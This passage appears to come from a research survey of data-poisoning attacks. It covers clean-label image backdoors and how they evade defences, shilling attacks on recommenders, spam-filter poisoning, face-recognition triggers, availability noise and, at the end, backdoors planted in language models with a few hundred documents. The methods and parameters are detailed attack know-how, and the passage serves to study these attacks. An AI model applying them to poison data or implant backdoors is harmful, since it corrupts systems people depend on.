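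Li and colleagues tested three triggers under these limits on CIFAR-10, with a VGG-16 network as the victim. BadNets stamps a 2 × 2 pixel patch on the image. Blended mixes in another picture at 15% strength. The third trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a pattern optimised to push almost any image towards the target class. They optimised it on a model trained on all the clean data, which a real attacker of this kind would not have.

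Attack success fell under every limit: with fewer poisons (especially for Blended), with poisons from fewer classes, and with more poisons from ImageNet and fewer from CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues present most of these results as curves, so the exact drops are hard to state. Poisoning only the target class with correct labels was harder than poisoning a single other class with false labels, as the logistic example would predict. Attackers with images from the wrong source generally did better than those with images from too few classes.

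These losses came mainly from limits on which images the attackers could poison, and how many, so they are weak evidence of how much knowing D helps. BadNets and Blended use fixed patterns that are not computed from the data, so knowing more of D would not improve them. In the test of number-constrained attackers, the researchers varied the number of poisons, not the number of clean examples that the attacker could study. The optimised trigger also lost effectiveness, even though it was designed using all of D.

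### Why ordinary features interfere with the trigger

Li and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call entanglement. An efficient backdoor would make the model respond to the trigger whatever else is in the image. But a model uses every feature that helps it fit the training data, including the ordinary features of the poisoned images.

The variety of the poisons can matter even when their number stays the same. Suppose an attacker has only pictures of trucks and labels the triggered ones "bird". The model can fit these poisons by learning that trucks with the trigger are birds. The backdoor may then not work on a ship with the trigger, because the truck features are missing. If the poisons come from all the classes, they have little in common except the trigger, so the model has to rely on it.

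A remedy is to remove the ordinary features from the poisons. This would normally take a model trained on the victim's classes, but Li and colleagues use CLIP, a public model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. CLIP converts images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, so it can measure how well a picture matches a description. For each of the C classes, the attacker writes a prompt such as "a photo of a truck". The attacker then looks for faint noise δ that makes the picture match every prompt equally well:

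minimise over δ: ‖q(x + δ) − (1/C, …, 1/C)‖²,

where q(x + δ) lists the picture's similarity to each prompt, scaled to add up to 1. No pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 levels, so a person still sees a truck. In the logistic example, erasing the ordinary features of a bird would lower b from 4 to 0. The poison's effect on τ would rise from 0.018 to 0.5, or about 28 times.

Li and colleagues also use CLIP to design two triggers. One is a universal adversarial perturbation computed on CLIP instead of on a model trained on D. The other does not depend on the target class. The attacker optimises it so that different images carrying the trigger have CLIP features similar to each other's but different from those of their own clean versions. A trigger that dominates an image's CLIP features in this way should also be easy for the victim's network to learn.

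On CIFAR-100, with a number-constrained attacker and a VGG-16 victim, BadNets succeeded 87.8% of the time, Blended 82.5%, and the two CLIP triggers 98.4% and 98.8%. Erasing the ordinary features helped most when the attacker could poison only the target class with correct labels. It raised the success of BadNets by 187%, Blended by 150%, and the CLIP triggers by 110% and 229%.

These increases are relative, and a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the rates before erasing must have been below about 35%, 40%, 48% and 30%. Even the triggers designed with CLIP were therefore weak in this setting without erasing. With images from the wrong source and a MobileNet-V2 victim, erasing slightly reduced the success of the CLIP triggers. None of the methods noticeably lowered the model's accuracy on clean images.

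Unlike Narcissus, the erasing step requires a list of the victim's classes. An attacker can easily guess this list for common objects but not for a private face-recognition system. The main CIFAR-100 experiments compare the CLIP triggers only with BadNets and Blended, so we cannot tell from them whether an attacker with a single class would do better with CLIP or with Narcissus.

For common kinds of images, an attacker can use a public model such as CLIP instead of collecting part of the substitute dataset.

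### Choosing which images to poison

Narcissus puts its trigger on randomly chosen target-class images. *Clean-label Backdoor Attacks by Selectively Poisoning with Limited Information from Target Class* points out that images contribute unequally to a backdoor. An attacker who can poison only a few images may therefore gain by choosing them carefully. In the logistic example, a triggered bird with b = 1 would raise τ about 15 times as fast as one with b = 4. An attacker who has only birds cannot measure b directly, because it depends on how birds differ from the other classes. But the attacker could use a public network to look for birds that are unlike most other birds, in the hope that these will also be hard for the victim's model to classify.

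Choosing which images to poison can also help the poisons escape detection. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, studied this mainly for attacks that change the labels. If the attacker stamps a trigger on randomly chosen images of trucks and relabels them "bird", most of the poisons are typical trucks. In the trained network's features, they cluster away from the real birds, so a defender can find them by looking for outliers among the images labelled "bird".

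He and colleagues therefore choose trucks that already look somewhat like birds. A surrogate assigns each image a probability for every class, and the attacker poisons images for which

|s(true class) − s(target class)| ≤ ε,

which means that the surrogate can hardly decide between the two. A simple model shows why this makes detection harder. If the target class fills a disc of radius r in feature space evenly, its standard deviation in any direction is r/2. A poison at a distance of 3r from the centre is then six standard deviations away, while one at 1.5r is only three. The disadvantage is that a poison near the boundary moves the boundary less, so the backdoor is somewhat weaker when the victim has no defence.

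He and colleagues also tested attackers who could poison only a small part of CIFAR-10. Each attacker put a BadNets trigger on a tenth of the images available to them. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent with no defence and with each of three defences. Spectral Signatures removes training examples whose features are outliers, STRIP also detects outliers, and Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model.

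| Images available | Poisons | Selection | No defence | Spectral Signatures | STRIP | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (10%) | 500 | Random | 99.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 5,000 (10%) | 500 | Near the boundary | 93.7 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 14.4 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 250 | Random | 98.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2,500 (5%) | 250 | Near the boundary | 92.9 | 12.4 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| 500 (1%) | 50 | Random | 97.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
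| 500 (1%) | 50 | Near the boundary | 92.3 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

An attacker limited to 1% of the images did almost as well as one with 10% when there was no defence. Selection made the attack several times more successful against defences, which still stopped at least 84% of triggered inputs.

An attacker with more images to choose from can also be more selective. In the main experiments, where the attacker could poison any image, 100 images (0.2% of the training set) had ε = 0.2. When these were the poisons, the attack succeeded 20.2% of the time against Spectral Signatures. A random 5,000 images would include only about ten that close to the boundary, but the attacker in the first rows of the table had to pick 500. Most of those must have been further away, which may be why the attack did worse with five times as many poisons.

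It is less certain that the attackers in the table knew only part of the data. The method normally trains its surrogate on the entire clean training set, and the description of this experiment limits which images the attacker can poison but doesn't specify which images the surrogate was trained on. With only 500 training images, a surrogate would estimate the boundary much less accurately. The results are therefore good evidence about attackers with limited control over D, but weaker evidence about attackers with limited knowledge of it.

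### Defences against Narcissus

Neural Cleanse almost eliminated the randomly placed BadNets triggers in these tests, but it did not detect Narcissus in a 2022 test by Zeng and colleagues. The defence reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger stands out. It assumes that the real trigger covers a small area, but a Narcissus trigger covers the whole image, as did the patterns the defence reconstructed for innocent classes.

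Three other defences of the time also failed or gave unreliable results:

- Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the network. It lowered the attack's success from 97.1% to 90.8% at best, and stronger retraining ruined the model.
- I-BAU repeatedly reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it. It weakened the attack, but its results were still erratic after 100 rounds. It also began to remove real features of the classes, which lowered accuracy.
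- Anti-Backdoor Learning isolates the examples that the model learns fastest, on the assumption that these are the poisons. Of the 500 images it isolated, three were birds and none was a poison. The attack still succeeded 98.5% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues attribute these failures to the trigger's design. The trigger's features resemble those the model needs to recognise real birds, the target class, so a defence that removes them also damages the model. This resemblance may also be why the attack can work without data from the other classes. But the tests cover only defences that existed in 2022, and defenders may have found better methods since.

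A detector that looks for fine-grained noise did work against the original attack. The optimised trigger contains a lot of this noise, which is rare in natural photographs, and the detector found every poisoned image. The attacker can respond by allowing only smooth patterns, which reduced the detection rate to 59%. However, to reach a 90% success rate with a smooth trigger, Zeng and colleagues had to poison 0.8% of the training set, which is 400 bird images instead of 25, or 8% of the class.

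## How many of a recommender's ratings must an attacker see?

An attacker who copies images from the web rarely knows what share of the victim's training data they hold. That share is easier to estimate for a recommender system, which suggests films or products based on what the user and others have rated, bought or clicked on. Many sites publish their users' ratings, so an attacker can collect part of the real training set with a crawler.

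These data form a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item, and most of its cells are empty. MovieLens-1M, a standard collection of film ratings, has 6,040 users and 3,706 films but only about a million ratings, which fill 4.5% of the cells. An attacker poisons the matrix by adding fake users, each with a row of ratings. Every fake user gives the target item the highest rating to promote it or the lowest to demote it. The fake users also rate other items, called filler items, so that the system treats them as similar to real users. In *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues say that recommenders are vulnerable to such attacks mostly because they are open and rely on users' own judgments.

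### Random and average attacks

Two early attacks need no individual ratings. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested them on about a million 1-to-5 MovieLens ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users. In the random attack, fake users draw their filler ratings from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all ratings (3.6 and 1.1), so the attacker needs only those two numbers. In the average attack, they draw each rating from a distribution centred on that film's own mean. The attacker needs 3,404 means, but MovieLens displays them, and the Internet Movie Database publishes similar ones.

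Lam and Riedl attacked two kinds of recommender. A user-user system predicts someone's rating of a film from the ratings of up to 20 similar users. An item-item system predicts it from the person's own ratings of up to 20 similar films. For the 22 films they promoted, the table shows the average rise in predicted ratings and how much more often the films appeared in users' top 40 recommendations.

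| Recommender | Fake users | Rise in rating, random attack | Rise in rating, average attack | Increase in top-40 appearances, random attack | Increase in top-40 appearances, average attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-user | 25 | 0.50 | 1.03 | 711% | 1,286% |
| User-user | 100 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1,649% | 1,918% |
| Item-item | 25 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 150% | 158% |
| Item-item | 100 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 229% | 117% |

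Against the user-user system, 25 fake users built from the film means raised predicted ratings more than 100 built without them. We can estimate why. When predicting a person's ratings, the system ignores any user whose ratings have a correlation below 0.1 with that person's. For an average person, who has rated 134 films, the correlation with a random fake user has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√134 = 0.086, so about 12 in 100 random fake users would pass the threshold by luck. If film means have a standard deviation of 0.5 and individual ratings vary around them with a standard deviation of 1.1, a fake user built from the film means (the "average attack") has an expected correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 1.21) = 0.17, and about 80 in 100 would pass.

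Knowing the means was less useful against the item-item system. The average attack raised the predicted ratings, but with 100 fake users, the random attack put the films into more top-40 lists. Neither attack had much effect, since the average list still contained fewer than one of the 22 films afterwards. Demotion, however, worked only with the means. With 100 fake users, the average attack reduced top-40 appearances by 71%, while the random attack more than quadrupled them. Lam and Riedl could not fully explain this reversal.

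These attacks also used a large amount of poison, because each fake user rated every film. A hundred fake users added about 340,000 ratings, a third as many as all the real users had given. A real attacker would probably have to rate fewer films to avoid notice, and each fake user would then have less in common with real users.

O'Mahony (2005), in *Recommender Systems*, showed that certain statistics about the ratings were enough for a successful attack, and that attacks could still succeed with little of this information. Burke, Mobasher and Bhaumik later studied a segment attack, which targets users with similar tastes. To promote a horror film, for example, an attacker could have fake users give high ratings to well-known horror films. This requires some knowledge of films but little knowledge of the particular system, and the attack was highly effective against both user-based and item-based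 recommenders.

### What optimised attacks need the ratings for

Newer attacks choose the filler items by training a surrogate recommender on the ratings the attacker has collected. Many recommenders use matrix factorisation, which gives each user u a list of numbers pᵤ and each item i a list qᵢ, and predicts the user's interest in the item as

pᵤ · qᵢ.

When a fake user rates the target item highly, training moves the item's list towards the fake user's list. The filler items determine the fake user's list, so the attacker wants fillers that put it close to the lists of many real users. Choosing them requires estimates of the items' lists, which the attacker can learn from ratings.

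*Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) assumes that the attacker has all or part of the training data, and improves how the fake ratings are optimised. Earlier attacks adjusted these ratings without accounting for their effect on the trained parameters. In a test on artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, tracing that effect back through all 100 training steps put the target item in 56.8% of users' top-ten lists, compared with 36.8% when it was traced through only five steps. Cruder optimisation can therefore make an attack much less effective even when the attacker has all the data, so a comparison between attackers with different amounts of data should use the same method for all of them.

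### Seeing 30% of the ratings

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) made such a comparison in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*. (They are not the group behind MetaPoison.) They attacked NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network and uses only whether someone rated an item, not the score.

The attacker first trains a surrogate on the observed ratings, then trains it further so that it recommends the target to more users. The resulting model approximates the victim's model after a successful attack. For each fake user, the attacker chooses as fillers the items that the surrogate scores highest. Each time an item serves as a filler, the attacker multiplies its chance of selection by a constant such as 0.8, so that the fake users do not all rate the same items. The method does not distinguish ratings that the attacker failed to collect from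 ratings that users never gave.

Huang and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-1M with fake users equal to 5% of the real ones, or 302 accounts. One attacker saw 30% of the ratings, and another saw all the ratings of 30% of the users. The victim always trained on the full matrix. The table gives the hit ratio, the percentage of real users who had the target film in their top ten recommendations, averaged over randomly chosen target films.

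| Attack | All ratings seen | 30% of ratings seen | 30% of users seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random fillers | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Bandwagon | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Designed for matrix factorisation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The percentages are small because each list holds only ten of the 3,706 films, which gives the average film a hit ratio of 0.27%. Even so, 302 fake accounts put the target film in the lists of only about 50 more real users.

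The attacker with 30% of the ratings kept 91% of the increase over no attack. That figure understates how much the missing data mattered, because random fillers need no ratings and already produce most of the increase. The optimised attack beat random fillers by 0.30 points with all the ratings, 0.23 with 30% of the ratings, and 0.22 with 30% of the users. By this measure, an attacker with partial data kept about three quarters of the benefit of seeing the ratings.

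The other two attacks did worse with partial data than random fillers did. This is surprising for the bandwagon attack, which takes a tenth of its fillers from the most popular films and picks the rest at random. When the attacker saw 30% of the ratings, the average film still had about 81 visible ratings, which should be enough to identify most of the popular films. The fall from 0.80 to 0.60 may therefore have little to do with missing data. The full-data figures are averages over only five target films, so the smaller fall from 0.99 to 0.92 could also be partly chance.

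These experiments test only one partial level, 30%, so they cannot show where the attack would start to fail. They also give the attacker the victim's architecture. In a separate test on the smaller MovieLens-100K, with all ratings visible, using the wrong number of network layers made almost no difference (1.50% compared with 1.51%). Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who saw only some of the ratings and also used the wrong number of layers.

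### Missing ratings and false ones

A site may also add false records to protect its users' privacy, making some of the attacker's data wrong. *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) presents two attacks designed for this situation. The data record only whether a user interacted with an item, so a blank can mean the user ignored the item or the record is missing.

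Their first attack, RAPU-G, estimates which of these is more likely. Let K be the estimated share of records that the attacker's data have kept, averaged over the user's share and the item's share. Let a measure how well a blank agrees with the surrogate's prediction. Leaving false records aside, the chance that a blank is genuine is

Ka / (Ka + 1 − K).

Zhang and colleagues start with K = 0.8 and calculate a from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the surrogate predicts no interest (0), the formula gives 0.84, so the blank is probably genuine. If it predicts strong interest (1), the formula gives 0.02, so the record is probably missing. The surrogate then learns mainly from the records that appear genuine, and the attacker repeats the estimate as training continues. A similar calculation gives less weight to interactions that are probably false. Early mistakes could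 reinforce themselves, because the surrogate's own predictions determine how much weight each record gets in its training.

The second attack, RAPU-R, is simpler. It works out what kind of fake user would move the target item in the right direction, then looks for suitable filler items among the most popular 10%. Popular items are likely to have enough records for a good estimate even when some are missing.

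In the main experiment, the attacker had 90% of the original dataset's records, plus false records equal in number to 10% of the dataset. The attacker did not know the victim's model and always used matrix factorisation as the surrogate. The table shows results with fake users numbering 5% of the real ones, or about 47 on MovieLens-100K and 400 on a collection of Amazon video purchases and ratings. A hit means that at least one of five target items appeared in a user's top 50, so these percentages are not comparable with those of Huang and colleagues. RevAdv is the attack by Tang and colleagues.

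| Data | Victim's model | No attack | Random | RevAdv | RAPU-R | RAPU-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Matrix factorisation | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| MovieLens | Neural collaborative filtering | 8.1 | 13.9 | 19.6 | 19.5 | 21.3 |
| MovieLens | LightGCN (graph-based) | 6.8 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 16.0 |
| Amazon | Matrix factorisation | 0.7 | 10.0 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Amazon | Neural collaborative filtering | 3.7 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 14.8 | 21.9 |
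| Amazon | LightGCN (graph-based) | 2.3 | 14.9 | 33.9 | 32.4 | 49.8 |

RAPU-G beat RevAdv in every case, including those with fewer fake users. Its treatment of missing data may not be the reason, because RAPU-G also has a different objective and favours popular fillers. Better evidence comes from tests in which Zhang and colleagues removed different shares of the MovieLens records. RAPU-G's success against the neural and graph-based models hardly changed, while RevAdv's fell. False records could weaken an attack more than missing ones. When they made up 20% of the data, RevAdv was no better against matrix factorisation than much simpler attacks, but RAPU-G kept a clear lead. Zhang and colleagues show these results only in charts.

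The researchers removed records at random, which is easier to correct for than the gaps in a real crawl. A crawler may miss everyone with a private profile, for example, and those users may have different tastes from other users.

The number of records per item probably matters more than the percentage the attacker sees. A film in MovieLens-1M has 270 ratings on average, so an attacker who sees 30% of them still has about 80 to learn from. The Amazon data have about eight records per item, and 30% of those would be only two or three. Huang and colleagues' result may therefore not hold for a shop with many rarely bought products.

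### Why image classifiers may be different

All of these partial datasets come from the victim's own matrix. Even the attacker who saw only 30% of the users had ratings of the same films that the victim would recommend. An attacker whose photographs are disjoint from the victim's shares no fixed list of items with the victim, and relies on two networks trained on different pictures representing the target similarly.

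A closer equivalent would be to split the users of MovieLens-1M in half, give one half to the attacker and train the victim on the other, as the VenoMave experiment did with speakers. The attacker would then have none of the victim's ratings, but would still have ratings of the same films. Some attackers might not even have those. *Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (2023) criticises most earlier attacks for requiring complete knowledge of the data, and mentions work that transfers knowledge from other sources to attack a recommender. Evidence from such attacks would be more relevant than the 30% results to someone with a disjoint set of images.

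Fake users can also vote for the target directly, which is why random fillers work at all. A clean-label attacker cannot add the target photograph with the wrong label. Huang and colleagues ran a test closer to this restriction, in which the fake users no longer rated the target automatically. On MovieLens-100K, with fake users equal to 5% of the real ones, random fillers then had no effect, leaving the hit ratio at 0.25%. The optimised attack still raised it to 0.64%, compared with 1.51% when every fake user rated the target. Only the attack that used the real ratings worked in that test, but it used all of them, and the researchers did not repeat the test with 30% of the ratings.

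## Which attacks need none of the victim's clean data?

Attackers can poison spam filters, face recognisers and language models without the victim's clean data, just as they can poison recommender systems using fake users with random filler ratings. They still need some general knowledge, such as the language of the victim's email or the name of a class.

### Ordinary words and a spam filter

An attacker can ruin some spam filters by sending emails full of ordinary words. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested this attack on SpamBayes, a free filter that had more than 700,000 downloads.

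SpamBayes gives every word a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate email. Let S and H be the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training data, and let S(w) and H(w) be the numbers of each that contain the word w. The score of w is

H·S(w) / (H·S(w) + S·H(w)),

which is 0 for a word that has appeared only in legitimate email and 1 for a word that has appeared only in spam. The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a default value, then combines up to 150 of the most telling words in a new email into a single score. By default, it accepts emails that score up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest "unsure".

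The attack emails are unsolicited, so the victim correctly labels them as spam, which makes this a clean-label attack. When the filter retrains, the words in those emails get higher spam scores, and legitimate emails that contain the same words begin to look like spam. The attacker hopes the victim will lose so much legitimate email that they turn the filter off.

We can use the formula to see which words matter. Suppose the victim has 5,000 emails of each kind and receives 101 attack emails that all contain the word. The table ignores the adjustment for rare words.

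| Legitimate emails with the word | Spam emails with the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The attack hardly affects very common words, but it completely changes the scores of words that the victim's email rarely contains.

Nelson and colleagues also explain why the attacker doesn't need to know the victim's email. Adding one word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never makes a message look less like spam. The best attack therefore includes every word that might appear in the victim's legitimate email. When the researchers simulated this attack, the filter soon labeled all legitimate email as spam.

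No attacker could send the ideal list in practice, so the researchers tried two substitutes: a standard English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the 90,000 most frequent words in posts on Usenet, an old network of online discussion groups. The Usenet list did clearly better, although it was shorter, because it included slang and common misspellings. The lists shared about 61,000 words, so the roughly 29,000 words only in the Usenet list were more useful to the attacker than the 38,000 only in the dictionary.

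With 101 attack emails in a training set of about 10,000, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate email. Nelson and colleagues give the rate for the dictionary only in a chart. They conclude that most users would gain nothing from the filter after any of the three attacks.

The attack emails were only 1% of the messages, but they were extremely long. When they made up 2% of the messages, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the ordinary emails, so at 1% they would have supplied about three quarters of the words in the training data. An attacker who knew more about the victim's vocabulary could send much shorter emails.

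Knowing about a particular email helps the attacker even more. In a focused attack, the attacker tries to block one future message, such as a competitor's bid, by sending emails that contain words it is likely to use. With 300 attack emails added to 5,000 ordinary ones, guessing 30% of the words in each target message changed the filter's decision on 60% of the 20 targets. The attacker still has none of the training data.

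Not knowing the victim's email also makes the dictionary attack easier to detect. The attack emails harm the filtering of almost all legitimate email, so the damage is visible in any sample. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each suspect email and compared their mistakes on 50 other messages. Each dictionary email made the filter recognise at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, compared with at most 4.4 fewer for ordinary spam. A cut-off between these values caught every dictionary email without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested. It did not catch the focused attack, which mainly harms the filtering of a message that has not yet arrived.

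### Fixed triggers on faces

A backdoor attacker who can use false labels needs even less general knowledge. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an attacker who wants a face-recognition system to mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for a particular employee. The attacker pastes the glasses onto photographs of other people and labels them with the employee's name. The paper assumes the attacker knows nothing about the victim's network and has no training data except the poisons.

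The researchers tested this on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. With 57 poisoned images and medium-sized glasses, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time and hardly changed accuracy on ordinary faces. The poisoned images were about 0.01% of the data, but they would typically make up about a tenth of the images under the target's name, because the average person had fewer than 500 images.

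The test does not quite match the threat model. Chen and colleagues split one face collection into separate sets for training, making poisons and testing, so the attacker had different images from the victim's but drew them from the same distribution. The images were video frames, so unless the researchers kept each video within one set, some of the attacker's frames may have been almost identical to the victim's.

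However, the attack probably doesn't depend on this similarity. In a simpler version, the attacker adds five copies of one photograph, each with slightly different random noise and labeled with the target's name. In all ten experiments, this made the model mistake the photograph and new noisy copies of it for the target. It also worked with each of 50 photographs the researchers took of five friends, who weren't in the face collection. This attacker needs only one photograph and a name that the system will learn.

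Real glasses gave less consistent results. With 40 poisons, the system misidentified two of the five friends in every photograph where they wore the sunglasses. For the other three, even 200 poisons did not work every time. The poisons included photographs of the other friends in the same glasses, so the attacker had to collect some new images, but none had to come from the victim.

Without a surrogate, the attacker cannot tell in advance how well a trigger will work. Chen and colleagues tested poisons with faint glasses, at 20% opacity. With 57 poisons, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time using purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time using large black-framed reading glasses. The sunglasses may have been easier to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisons, every pair of glasses worked more than 90% of the time, so an attacker who cannot compare triggers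 can compensate by adding more poisons.

The attacker can also make the trigger stronger after the victim has trained the model. With 115 poisons containing a random pattern at 20% opacity, the attack succeeded 54% of the time when the attacker later used the same opacity and 97% of the time at 50% opacity. A targeted attacker cannot do this, because the target image must stay unmodified.

These results assume that someone accepts the false labels. Chen and colleagues suggest an insider on the data-collection team. Such an insider might well be able to read the training data too, but the attack would not use it. Narcissus uses correct labels instead, so it needs examples of one class.

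Clean data can still make the backdoor harder to implant. When the victim started from a network pretrained on clean faces and trained only its last layer, the attack with the solid purple sunglasses succeeded 86% of the time with 115 poisoned images and needed 230 to exceed 90%. With the faint sunglasses, the attack needed about ten times as many poisoned images as it did against a network trained from scratch.

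### Noise that gives away the label

Some availability attacks also use a fixed pattern, but add it to every training image. Researchers developed these attacks mainly to help people stop companies from training on their photographs without permission. The owner adds faint noise to the images before publishing them, so that a model trained on them works badly on ordinary images. In the usual experiment, the owner alters every training image, so all the victim's data are poisons and D is empty. Even so, many earlier methods needed the original images to train a surrogate model for computing the noise.

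In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined the noise from four of these methods. They trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, and it fit the class labels with 91.5% to 100% accuracy. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the same kind of classifier reached only 49.9%. Noise with this property is called linearly separable, because flat boundaries are enough to separate the classes.

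A program can generate linearly separable noise directly, without using the images. It chooses a different centre for each class, draws coarse random patterns around that centre, and scales them down until they are hard to see. For CIFAR-10, this took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for two of the earlier methods. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images classified only 13.5% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.7% after ordinary training and 10% for random guessing.

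Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, used another kind of noise, in which each value is a weighted sum of eight values already placed in a 3 × 3 window:

xₜ = β₁xₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₂ + … + β₈xₜ₋₈.

The weights β differ between classes. If a network computes the weighted sum for one class and subtracts xₜ, the result is zero everywhere in that class's noise, but usually not in another class's noise. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, already compute weighted sums over small windows, so they can easily detect this difference.

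The researchers used the same ten sets of weights for three image datasets. Test accuracy fell from 93.6% to 11.8% on CIFAR-10, from 83.7% to 11.7% on STL-10 (larger photographs of objects) and from 96.4% to 6.8% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The attacker only needs to know each image's size and class. But all images in a class need the same kind of noise, so separate contributors would have to coordinate.

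The noise works because the model can fit the training data more easily by using it than by recognising objects. As in the logistic example from the discussion of backdoors, a model learns little from an image it already classifies confidently. If the noise alone is enough for a confident classification, the model learns little from the rest of the image. The test images don't contain the noise, and the model has learned almost nothing else it can use to classify them.

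### Why clean images weaken the noise

A clean image does not contain the noise, so the model has to learn ordinary features to classify it, and those features also work on test images. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) measured how quickly the attacks weaken when the victim also has some clean images. The table gives the victim's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent. Without poisoning, it was 94.1%.

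| Share of images altered | Linearly separable noise | Autoregressive noise | Parameter matching, substitute data | Parameter matching, victim's clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.1 | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.8 |
| 80% | 88.1 | 88.4 | 60.2 | 57.8 |
| 60% | 91.4 | 91.8 | 64.1 | 63.8 |
| 40% | 92.8 | 93.2 | 72.0 | 71.5 |

When only a fifth of the data was clean, accuracy under both kinds of surrogate-free noise returned to about 88%. Most of the remaining loss probably came from having fewer useful images. In the earlier experiments by Yu and colleagues, a model trained on only the clean fifth reached 86.5%, and adding the altered images changed this to 86.3%. The noise made those images useless to the victim, as an owner who objects to scraping would want, but did almost no further damage.

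The noise can do more damage when clean images are very scarce. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained models on data that was only 5% clean, and these models reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for models trained on the clean images alone. A victim who knew about the noise would do better to discard the altered images.

Clean images also have to belong to the altered class to preserve the model's accuracy on it. When Yu and colleagues altered every training image of one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.7%. In a face dataset of 10,575 people, they altered all the training images of 50 people. The model recognised those 50 people 13.6% of the time and the others more than 80% of the time. Someone who alters all their photographs may therefore be able to keep a model from recognising them, but older photographs already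 online could undo the protection.

The last two columns of the table are for parameter matching, an attack that Yu and Sakuma designed for victims with some clean data. The attacker trains a surrogate on altered and clean images and adjusts the noise until the surrogate's parameters approach those of a model trained partly on wrong labels. The attack needs clean images, but they do not have to be the victim's. Across four datasets, with 40% to 80% of the images altered, using substitute clean data instead of the victim's own raised accuracy under the attack by at most 3.2 points.

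That comparison may slightly favour the substitute. Yu and Sakuma split each dataset into two parts when the attacker knew the victim's clean images, but into three when the attacker had separate ones. If they used the whole dataset each time, the victim had fewer training images in the three-way split, which would lower its accuracy even if the attack were no better. Parameter matching also needs fairly strong noise. For the results in the table, each pixel value could change by up to 25 of its 255 levels. When 80% of the images were altered, lowering that limit to 16 raised accuracy from 60.2% to 78.0%.

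### A few hundred documents in a language model

Developers train large language models mostly on text from the public web, in amounts that no attacker could read or match. Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much and twice as much text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a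 trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-parameter model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by 50, and all the models ended above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

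These results show that the required number of poisoned documents does not grow in proportion to the training data, but they don't show that it is exactly constant. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the minimum could have been 120 for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. They also didn't train any models above 13 billion parameters.

Smaller experiments with other behaviours gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisons from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisons the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000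 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisons the attack needed.

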